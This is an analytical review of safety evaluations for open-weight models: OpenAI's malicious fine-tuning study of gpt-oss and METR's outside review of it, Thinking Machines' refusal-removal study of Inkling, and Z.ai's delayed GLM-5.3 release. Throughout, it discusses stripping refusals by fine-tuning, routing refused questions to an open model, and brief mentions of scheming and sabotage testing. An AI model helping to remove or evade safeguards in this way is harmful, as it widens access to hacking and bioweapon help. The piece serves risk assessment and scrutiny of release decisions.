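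They also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty.

The training appeared to improve the score on professional CTFs slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3 when each model had twelve attempts per challenge. Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints.

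Removing refusals could not raise the scores, because the released gpt-oss never refused on these tests. Browsing did not help much either. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw came from poor general working habits. The model misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches too early or made errors in using its tools. It had already been trained extensively in such skills before release, so they were not surprised that further training on security puzzles added little.

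OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and had it propose several next steps at a time and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Attempts by the same model are not independent, since it tends to fail in the same way again. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with an extra parameter α:

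pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. The smaller α is, the less each new attempt adds. In a hypothetical case where p is 5%, the model would need about 28 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges if α were 1, and about 730 if α were 0.5. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Because such figures are so sensitive to α, this estimate is best read as "hundreds".

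Defenders might notice hundreds of attempts on a live network. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer would not face this risk, as the study acknowledges. Twelve attempts per challenge is a low limit for such an attacker.

The 0% scores on the cyber ranges are good evidence that gpt-oss could not carry out such operations by itself in the summer of 2025. They cannot show whether the training helped, because a model can improve a good deal and still fail every scenario. They also don't account for human help. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in this field to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations, and these attackers could step in wherever the model got stuck.

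### Testing the argument for release

OpenAI's argument for publishing gpt-oss has two parts. One concerns the absolute level of danger:

1. o3 was below the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity.
2. The altered gpt-oss was below o3.
3. Therefore the altered gpt-oss was below High.

Releasing gpt-oss would also make little difference, because existing open models already did about as well on most biology tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

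Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as well below the High threshold in cybersecurity, and the 0% scores on the cyber ranges support them. Biology is much less clear. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had decided internally in advance which scores would count as High, but it did not tell METR what they were and has not published them, so outsiders have to take the classification of o3 largely on trust.

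Greenblatt thought OpenAI's tests did not rule out High capability. He estimated a 35% chance that o3 would in retrospect meet the threshold and a 25% chance that gpt-oss would. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can accept OpenAI's ranking of the two models and still doubt its conclusion.

Biological ability consists of several skills, so a single lower score doesn't establish that the altered gpt-oss was below o3. The argument works only if gpt-oss is no better than o3 at each skill that counts towards High, or if its weaknesses outweigh its strengths.

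This condition nearly holds on OpenAI's four biology tests. The altered model was far behind o3 on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench and roughly level with it on Gryphon Free Response. The two were also about equal on Tacit Knowledge, though the sources disagree on which was ahead. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss led by one point, while the scores for the conference version show it 1.2 points behind.

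The condition fails on SecureBio's tests. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by 4.6 points on human pathogens and 1.3 on molecular biology, but trailed it by 6.9 on world-class biology. Across the three tests, gpt-oss averaged 50.1% and o3 averaged 50.4%. OpenAI writes that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth. The abstract's statement that the altered model "underperforms" o3 is therefore fair for laboratory troubleshooting but too simple for biological knowledge.

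o3 fell short of the experts because it was weaker at debugging experiments, and gpt-oss scored 11 points lower than o3 on ProtocolQA. If troubleshooting is the main obstacle for a novice, gpt-oss was further from High than o3 was, regardless of what it knew about pathogens. This makes OpenAI's conclusion plausible, though it relies heavily on 108 questions about written procedures. Someone with laboratory experience argues in a reply to Greenblatt's post that much of the skill lies in things that are hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample. Written tests might overstate the help a novice gets from a model, or miss help that would show up only in the laboratory.

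Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a baseline, to represent the most that someone could get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. This is a demanding standard for judging the ability of gpt-oss, but it overstates what attackers already had. A person misusing o3 had to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring and could lose their account, whereas a person running gpt-oss at home faces none of these obstacles. The open model can therefore pose a higher risk even if the two models' scores are equal.

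If existing open models were given the same treatment as gpt-oss, its lead on biology tests would probably shrink or disappear. On Gryphon Free Response, Qwen3 Thinking scored 5.3 points higher than the altered gpt-oss. On Tacit Knowledge, Kimi K2 was only 1.1 points behind without browsing, which had added 8.4 points to gpt-oss's score. The SecureBio results also suggest how much the rivals could have gained. On world-class biology, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7% and Perplexity Deep Research scored 43.1%.

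The TroubleshootingBench result is harder to dismiss. The altered gpt-oss scored 25.7%, against 18.4% for the best rival. Browsing and extra training had contributed only two points of that, and the model as released was already 4.6 points ahead. Wallace and colleagues describe both versions' leads as statistically significant. So gpt-oss probably did give open models some new ability in the area where experts still had an advantage. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release "may marginally increase biological capabilities".

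A small gain in capability could still do serious harm. Greenblatt guessed that the release might cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, averaged over many possible futures, most of which would have no such deaths. He still tentatively supported the release and thought it would save more lives than were lost in the long term, partly because open models help safety research. He also argued that the absolute level of risk matters more than the comparison with rivals if developers are to avoid a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues share part of this concern, since small gains over a series of releases could add up to High capability.

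Wallace and colleagues changed the last sentence of the abstract for the conference version. It originally said that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, and now says that they led the researchers to believe that the "net new harm" is limited. The study supports this claim about real-world harm only indirectly, because it uses test scores as the sole measure of what a model adds. Ease of use and the rate of made-up answers could also matter. In the model card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without web access, gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in a test of simple facts, so a novice who could not check its advice would be taking a risk by relying on it.

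### How long the comparison lasts

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while testing was still under way, and OpenAI cites their results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Within a few weeks, the same model had come to look less exceptional. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so whatever gpt-oss added in August 2025 has mostly lost its importance. Its absolute level of danger, however, does not fall when stronger rivals appear.

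The o3 comparison became outdated sooner. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). From then on, a developer could no longer use OpenAI's newest flagship as an example of a model safely below the threshold. It could still use o3, but a modern open model may well beat o3 without being High. To tell whether it was, the developer would need to know the threshold itself, which OpenAI has kept private.

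The tests have stayed in use longer than the baseline. OpenAI still ran ProtocolQA, Tacit Knowledge, TroubleshootingBench and professional CTFs on GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, so it could compare a later open model with gpt-oss on the same tests.

The scores of gpt-oss could also rise without any change to its weights. Wallace and colleagues used simple tool setups and had no training examples of previously unknown software flaws. They mention research in which systems that divide a task among several AI agents did better at hacking. Many of the failures on the hacking tests came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, so better software around the model might correct some of them. The cybersecurity result therefore most needs retesting. Extra data and browsing barely improved the weak results on laboratory troubleshooting, so those may hold for longer.

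## The outside review of OpenAI's tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in its malicious fine-tuning: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has researched how AI agents exploit software flaws. Following their advice, OpenAI added a new biology test and more relevant training data, and reported refusals separately from ability. METR published an account of its review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations, but gave no opinion on whether the fine-tuned model was below the "High" threshold. None of the reviewers repeated the fine-tuning.

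### What the reviewers were asked and shown

OpenAI's experiments were meant to test whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and METR's job was to improve them. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it improved elicitation or added a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. The time limit probably excluded some of the most informative options, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps novices.

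METR only had to check that OpenAI had clearly explained its reasons for choosing particular risk thresholds and had properly elicited the supporting evidence. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether those reasons were valid, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The draft's preliminary results also came from o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI ran experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the recommendations and took them into account, so the reviewers had a chance to influence the design. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, describes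 such reviews as most valuable at this early stage. However, METR gave its advice without seeing the results on which the release would depend, and it later judged OpenAI's response from the published paper.

### How much of the advice OpenAI took

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR had submitted 17: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three requests for information and one low-priority safeguard. (METR marked only six of these as urgent, so the total of 12 makes sense only if the reviewers' suggestions overlapped or OpenAI sorted them differently.)

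OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. The difference is probably a request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partly addressed. METR says OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. METR has published details of only its six urgent recommendations, so readers can't tell how much the four tests OpenAI did not adopt would have added.

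### Better tests of protocol debugging

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, because OpenAI's claim that o3 was below High depended heavily on its weak result there.

An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. METR does not say what was wrong or how far the scores fell. OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with a list of blocked websites, so models with web access may have been finding the original protocols online. The correction made the models look less capable, which helped OpenAI's case for release, but keeping the inflated scores would have been no better.

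OpenAI also responded by adding TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that are not available online. The models and twelve experts with PhDs answered the same 52 questions, one for each protocol. The altered gpt-oss scored 10.7 percentage points below the 80th-percentile expert, or between five and six questions. The test is too small to support fine distinctions, but OpenAI now had a second laboratory test on which o3 and gpt-oss scored below the experts.

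METR had also asked OpenAI to train the model on material more like ProtocolQA. Without such training, a low score might only have reflected unfamiliarity with the task. OpenAI added the protocols in which o3 had inserted errors to the training data. The small gains that followed make it less likely that a little more training on the task would have been enough to raise the score substantially, though a larger or more varied set of examples might have helped more.

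Another recommendation concerned OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test, an out-of-date version of SecureBio's test that included images, which gpt-oss cannot process. OpenAI ran text-only versions and updated to SecureBio's latest set of questions. Every model had beaten the average human score of 40% on the older test, but only one of the three altered versions of gpt-oss scored above 40% on the newer one. The choice of version therefore affects how expert the model appears, although the scores are not directly comparable.

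### Refusals, repeated attempts and the attacker

METR asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from lack of ability and to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI responded by publishing scores for a version trained only to stop refusing. Without those scores, a reader might have attributed most of the rise on Gryphon Free Response to the biology training.

METR also wanted graphs showing how scores change when a model uses more computing power on its answers. A single score can't show whether an attacker could reach a dangerous level just by trying more times. METR credits OpenAI with one such graph, for the test on which taking the most common of many answers did not help. Wallace and colleagues also plot how repeated attempts affect scores on hacking challenges, so the paper covers both biology and hacking, though biology only thinly.

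OpenAI's response on attackers with few resources was less complete. METR had asked what computing power, expertise and data such attackers would have. METR counts this request as implemented because the paper defines a threat model, but that threat model assumes an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the same capability someone could get for a few thousand dollars.

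OpenAI adopted another recommendation, to verify that the fine-tuning used good settings. It asked its own researchers which settings were best and changed them where necessary. OpenAI's staff know its training system better than anyone outside the company, but relying on them left no independent check on whether the training had been strong enough.

### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI explained why it turned down three urgent recommendations but did not say who made them. They were probably not METR's, since METR considers all six of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed.

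One suggestion was to run every test with best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces several answers and then picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little improvement from a full rerun. Its hacking results support that view, because a similar method hardly helped there. Those results are weaker evidence about biology, and Wallace and colleagues themselves list best-of-N selection with a language model as judge among the methods that might raise scores further.

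Another recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided a unique safety signal and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. If OpenAI had dropped ProtocolQA without adding TroubleshootingBench, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining biology test, and presenting o3 as below High would have been much harder.

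The third recommendation was to measure what an attacker could do with a closed and an open model together, using the open one whenever the closed one refuses. Suppose the closed model refuses a share r of the questions, and the open model scores g on average on those questions. If refusals count as zero, adding the open model raises the overall score by

r × g.

With invented figures of 60% refused and an average score of 70% on those questions, the gain would be 42 percentage points.

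OpenAI declined to do the calculation because closed models hardly ever refused its test questions, except on Gryphon Free Response. The refusal rate r was close to zero on the other tests, so the calculation would have shown almost no gain. But r was low because most of the questions were harmless in themselves, and someone planning an attack would also need to ask harmful ones. OpenAI could at least have done the calculation for Gryphon Free Response.

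### The thresholds METR could not see

METR's main remaining doubt is about how OpenAI defines High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would need to beat, and the reasons for them. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA added to the other tests, but otherwise said only that it uses a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had set private thresholds in advance, but didn't explain why it chose them or how it had registered them.

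These two answers are compatible because OpenAI's framework allows test scores to inform a broader judgement. However, outsiders cannot tell how much that judgement changed the outcome.

Two expert baselines in the model card illustrate the problem. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI gives the score of an expert at the 80th percentile as an "indicative threshold". On Tacit Knowledge, every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at that percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus answers. The altered gpt-oss would therefore exceed a Tacit Knowledge threshold set at the 80th percentile, but not one set at the consensus score.

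METR would ideally like developers to publish defined thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because developers sometimes need to add new tests, METR suggests that they instead update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

A nondisclosure agreement also limited what METR could publish. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication and asked for one material change. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response on the thresholds had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential. METR removed the reference and says its conclusions did not change. However, the deletion affected the one urgent issue METR considers unresolved, and readers cannot see how OpenAI's wording on it developed.

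Such terms are normal for OpenAI's outside assessors. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes contract excerpts that require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing and to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

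### Three kinds of outside check

Outsiders can check a study like this by reading its method, seeing unpublished results or running the fine-tuning themselves. The table shows how much of each they did before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

| Check | Who did it | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | METR, SecureBio and Kang | Unsuitable tests, gaps in the training data, vague assumptions | Errors in the actual training and test runs |
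| Seeing unpublished results | The same reviewers, using tests of the altered o4-mini | Refusals mistaken for inability, cheating, trouble with tools | Problems that arose only with gpt-oss |
| Running the fine-tuning | None of the reviewers | Coding mistakes, poor settings, training that stopped too early | Stronger attacks that nobody tried |

SecureBio went beyond the first two checks by testing a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. It used benchmarks, long biological design tasks, challenges for AI agents and manual attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. These tests could reveal abilities that OpenAI's own tests had missed, but not whether the fine-tuning had been weak, because a poorly trained model would score low on SecureBio's tests too.

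The paper also passed academic peer review for ICLR 2026, which gave the written method another outside reading, though only after the release.

OpenAI says it did not ask outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning because few organisations besides the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. It also doubted that outsiders' experiments would have led directly to insights about the worst case. This is a good reason not to expect METR to reproduce a training programme that might cost millions of dollars.

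It is a weaker reason for having no independent fine-tuning at all. Removing a model's refusals can cost little, and a modest outside experiment would have shown what a less well-equipped attacker could do, a question METR had raised. OpenAI could also have run a training plan designed by the reviewers on its own machines. The reviewers would then have had some control over the strength of the attack without needing OpenAI's hardware or methods.

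The biology tests were particularly worth repeating. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who repeat a developer's tests tend to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. The biology results for gpt-oss were critical to safety and hard to distinguish from those of o3, a model near the threshold. The Forum also reports that repeating tests often exposes faulty implementation, biased scoring or sensitivity to small changes in wording, and that reviewing the method alone cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

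OpenAI has since given outsiders more direct access to at least one closed model. Before publishing its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and began running its own set of software tasks. Its post again needed OpenAI's approval. SecureBio also tested the model before release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full capabilities, but SecureBio kept control of the methods, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Access to a version without safeguards lets outsiders measure S1, the score after refusals are removed. To estimate S2, they would also have to train the model further.

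## Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. As part of its safety assessment, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It concluded that they gave attackers no more help than existing open models. Its account gives no scores, training details or names of the models used for comparison, so outsiders cannot check the result. The study also seems to have covered only training that removes refusals, which is a serious gap for a model that the company promotes as a base for further training.

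### Internal and outside tests

The main account is Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post published after both releases. The lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions the altered models in only one phrase, as "refusal-suppressed variants intended to estimate latent capability with safeguards removed".

Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests in three areas. It measured the models' knowledge of CBRN weapons and hacking, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. It tested how they responded to direct requests for harmful content and how they behaved when using tools. It also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. The company reports that both models were in line with other open-weight models in all three areas.

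The only safety scores in the two model cards measure how the models respond to requests, including whether they refuse harmful ones. On the harmful requests in FORTRESS, a test about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 77.6% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Thinking Machines Lab called Inkling's built-in safeguards the strongest of any open-weight model it had compared on the test. But its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later, lists a score of 86.3% for another open model, MiniMax M2.7. Such scores are little help in judging what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

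The released version of Inkling-Small was slightly less likely to refuse than the preview version, scoring 71.6% on the same FORTRESS test, down from 75.6%. Between the two versions, the company trained the model on coding tasks for two more weeks, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 52.7% to 64.7%. The drop in refusals may be due to chance, but it would fit earlier findings that harmless training can make models less likely to refuse.

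The company's account does not specify whether it altered the preview of Inkling-Small or the version with extra training for its safety study. It was still testing Inkling-Small on 15 July. If it altered the preview, the hacking result comes from a model that is worse at programming than the one people can now download.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour.
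- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines Lab summarises all four sets of findings in one sentence, reporting that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models "or, where relevant", no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker. The second finding is much less informative about an open-weight model, and the summary does not show which of the two FAR.AI reached.

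The outside testers apparently did not work on the altered models. Thinking Machines writes that it gave them early access to Inkling, but describes making and testing the fine-tuned versions itself. FAR.AI could have removed Inkling's refusals itself with its own toolkit, by Dombrowski and colleagues, but only if it had the weights or access to fine-tuning. Thinking Machines does not say what kind of access it provided.

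### What the company disclosed

Thinking Machines Lab describes the fine-tuning study in one paragraph. The table shows which of the eight questions for judging a test on an altered model can be answered from that paragraph and the model cards.

| Question | Published answer |
|---|---|
| Which alterations? | Fine-tuning; no mention of steering or pruning |
| For which aim? | Making the models comply with harmful requests |
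| With what attacker budget? | None given |
| How wide a search for the best settings? | None described |
| With which tools? | None specified for the altered models |
| Against which baselines? | "Existing open-weight models", without names |
| Who checked the work? | No outside check described |
| What result would have stopped the release? | None given |

The company also leaves out how often the altered models still refused. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the models lacked ability or the training failed to remove the refusals. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss reports both the drop in refusals and the scores at each stage of training.

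The company describes the altered models' results as "comparable", which is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the models trail their rivals slightly or lead them by several points. The company does not say whether it removed the rivals' refusals too. If it did not, its own models had an advantage on any question that triggers refusals, and it would be more reassuring if they only matched the rivals.

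The company could publish overall scores, refusal rates and the names of rival models without helping anyone repeat the attack. The Inkling model card is brief on subjects other than safety too. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

The study has two strengths. Thinking Machines altered both model sizes, while OpenAI reported results only for an altered version of its larger one. Thinking Machines also states plainly that developers of open-weight models cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard, and it tested the models on that assumption.

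### Removing refusals is not the worst case

Thinking Machines Lab calls its work "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities", but the only training it describes made the models comply with harmful requests. Testing after such training measures S1, the score after removing refusals, but not S2, the score after further training in a dangerous field. This further training raised gpt-oss's scores on all four of OpenAI's own biology tests.

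Thinking Machines Lab's descriptions of Inkling suggest that further training could improve the model substantially. The company writes in its launch post that Inkling seems "capable of rapidly learning from fine-tuning", and that customers use their specialised knowledge to solve problems that even the best general models handle poorly. A malicious group with specialised knowledge could try to do the same.

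In its safety post, Thinking Machines Lab also cites an example of fine-tuning helping defenders. The winning team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. A model that is better at finding flaws can also help an attacker. The company also suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents in a model's training data, such as laboratory protocols, and that a model cannot easily work it out by general reasoning. If so, an attacker who has those documents could use fine-tuning to add knowledge that the original model lacks, however willing it is to answer.

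Fine-tuning also demands less skill than it used to. In a demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab asked Inkling to retrain itself to write without the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran it on the company's Tinker service and checked the result in about 27 minutes. Teaching a model a style is far easier than teaching it to troubleshoot a biology experiment, so the example shows only that a user can hand over some of the technical work to the model.

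A large gain from further training would not necessarily undermine the company's conclusion, because other open models might improve just as much. The important unknown is whether Inkling learns dangerous tasks faster or better than its rivals. The company could have tested this by giving Inkling and one strong rival the same extra training, and it was unusually well placed to do so because it runs a fine-tuning service.

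### The case for release

Thinking Machines Lab argued that neither model was more dangerous than models people could already download, and that neither made dangerous capabilities much easier to obtain. Removing refusals had not revealed substantially greater ability, and defenders already had to deal with models at least as strong. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models.

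General benchmarks make the claim about capability plausible. In the Thinking Machines Lab model card, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 82.7% for the open-weight GLM 5.2. It scored 87.2% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, behind GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and both Kimi models in the comparison. These benchmarks do not measure dangerous skills directly, but a model that trails its rivals in coding and science is unlikely to be far ahead of them in hacking and biology.

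The company acknowledges that this finding is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its suitability for customisation, or its accessibility could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. It publishes little evidence on any of these, though its other documents provide some relevant information about one.

Inkling-Small is more accessible than Inkling. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even in its compressed official version, while Inkling-Small needs 180, and Hugging Face offers a ready-made setup for the smaller model at $22 an hour. Inkling-Small therefore makes nearly the same general ability available to many more people. But DeepSeek had already released a model of similar size and ability, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the comparison by Thinking Machines Lab, it has 284 billion parameters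 to Inkling-Small's 276 billion, and both score 40% on a combined index of general ability. DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored only 32.0% on FORTRESS's harmful requests, so an attacker looking for a compliant model of that size already had an easier option.

The evidence on images and audio is weaker. Hugging Face describes Inkling as the first open model of about a trillion parameters, with a context window of a million tokens, to take text, images and audio directly, so there are fewer comparable models for these inputs. Thinking Machines' multimodal tests check whether the model responds properly to harmful prompts. They do not measure how useful the model becomes once it no longer refuses, for instance to a novice who photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. The company doesn't say whether it gave the altered models any images or audio.

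On customisation, the evidence consists of the fine-tuning study itself, which did not measure how much dangerous ability further training could add.

The argument also depends entirely on comparison with existing models. OpenAI at least claimed that its altered model was below a fixed level of danger, though it has not published the test scores that would count as reaching it. Thinking Machines names no such level, so its reasoning would allow the release of a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available. Defenders' exposure to such models does not show that they are coping with them.

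Thinking Machines Lab accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was already training more powerful successors when Inkling came out. The company promises a more detailed framework covering evaluations, criteria for access and conditions for stopping a release. Until it sets those conditions, outsiders cannot tell what result would lead it to withhold a model's weights.

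### Customers and outside researchers

Thinking Machines Lab wrote at Inkling's launch that it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects a model's safety and its ability to help people cause harm, but it gave no results. Customers could start changing the model before having any published evidence on how well its safeguards would survive ordinary training.

The model card leaves much of the safety work to developers, advising them to run their own safety evaluations for their intended use and to add filters, usage limits and monitoring. It also warns that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. The advice is sensible for a company building a chatbot, but someone who wants harmful answers will ignore it.

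Thinking Machines Lab places hosted fine-tuning, which it offers through Tinker, between ordinary API access and open weights, because customers can train the model on their own data while the company monitors use and can cut them off. This protection is limited for Inkling, since anyone refused service can download the weights and train the model elsewhere, where the company can't monitor or stop them.

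The company also announced "Tinker safety grants" to fund work on defences against misuse, and invited researchers to use Tinker to study fine-tuning and its risks. It gave no amounts or eligibility rules, and did not say whether grant holders may train models to comply with harmful requests, which repeating its study would require. Independent researchers could do this training without Tinker. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence, unlike the licence for Amazon's Ergo, does not ban removing safeguards, so their main obstacle is the cost of computing.

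### Inkling 2

Thinking Machines Lab changed the order of release for the second generation of Inkling. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the new model would be available first on Tinker, with closed weights. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. This let it see how customers used the model while it could still withdraw access, although a week is little time to notice misuse or act on a bad test result.

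Careful testing matters more for Inkling 2 Small than for the first Inkling because Thinking Machines Lab can rely less on the argument that its rivals are well ahead. Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, second to a DeepSeek model among the five open models the company compared.

Thinking Machines released a much smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, with open weights on 20 November. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, the model card covers internal safety tests and a study of whether people can still monitor the model's written reasoning. The reasoning study does not address what the model could do after someone retrained it, and it is unclear whether the new generation came with a fuller fine-tuning report.

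## GLM-5.3, a delayed release tested again by outsiders

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for about two weeks because the model was unusually good at hacking. Selected security partners could use it before the public release. Z.ai's model card gives detailed hacking scores but reports no test of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic, an American competitor, published such a test a month after the weights came out and found the safeguards easy to defeat. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already assessed the model by then and found it the strongest open-weight model at hacking, but clearly behind the best American models.

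### Two weeks of restricted access

Z.ai planned to use the delay to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, only vetted partners could use the model's most sensitive features for building exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On 18 August the weights were not yet on Hugging Face or ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai published them around the end of the month under the permissive MIT licence.

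Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI later wrote a risk management framework with Z.ai, so he is not fully independent. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

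A head start protects people only from flaws that defenders find and fix before it ends. Defenders can scan a lot of code in two weeks, but many users take longer than that just to install a fix after someone writes it.

A delay can also give governments time to test a model while its developer can still withhold the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, covered the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 when its weights were still to be released. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights, which was too late to affect the decision to publish them, though it could still inform defenders.

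### What Z.ai tested

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The table shows some of the card's hacking results. CyberGym tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, and the other two tests cover exploitation.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Best closed model listed |
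|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 led slightly at finding flaws but was far behind the best closed models at exploiting them, though it more than doubled its predecessor's scores on both exploitation tests. Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, so Z.ai intended at least part of the improvement.

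*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai also tested the model on real software, working with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. These results show what GLM-5.3 can do for a skilled team, but not how it responds to a criminal or how long its refusals would last once people had the weights.

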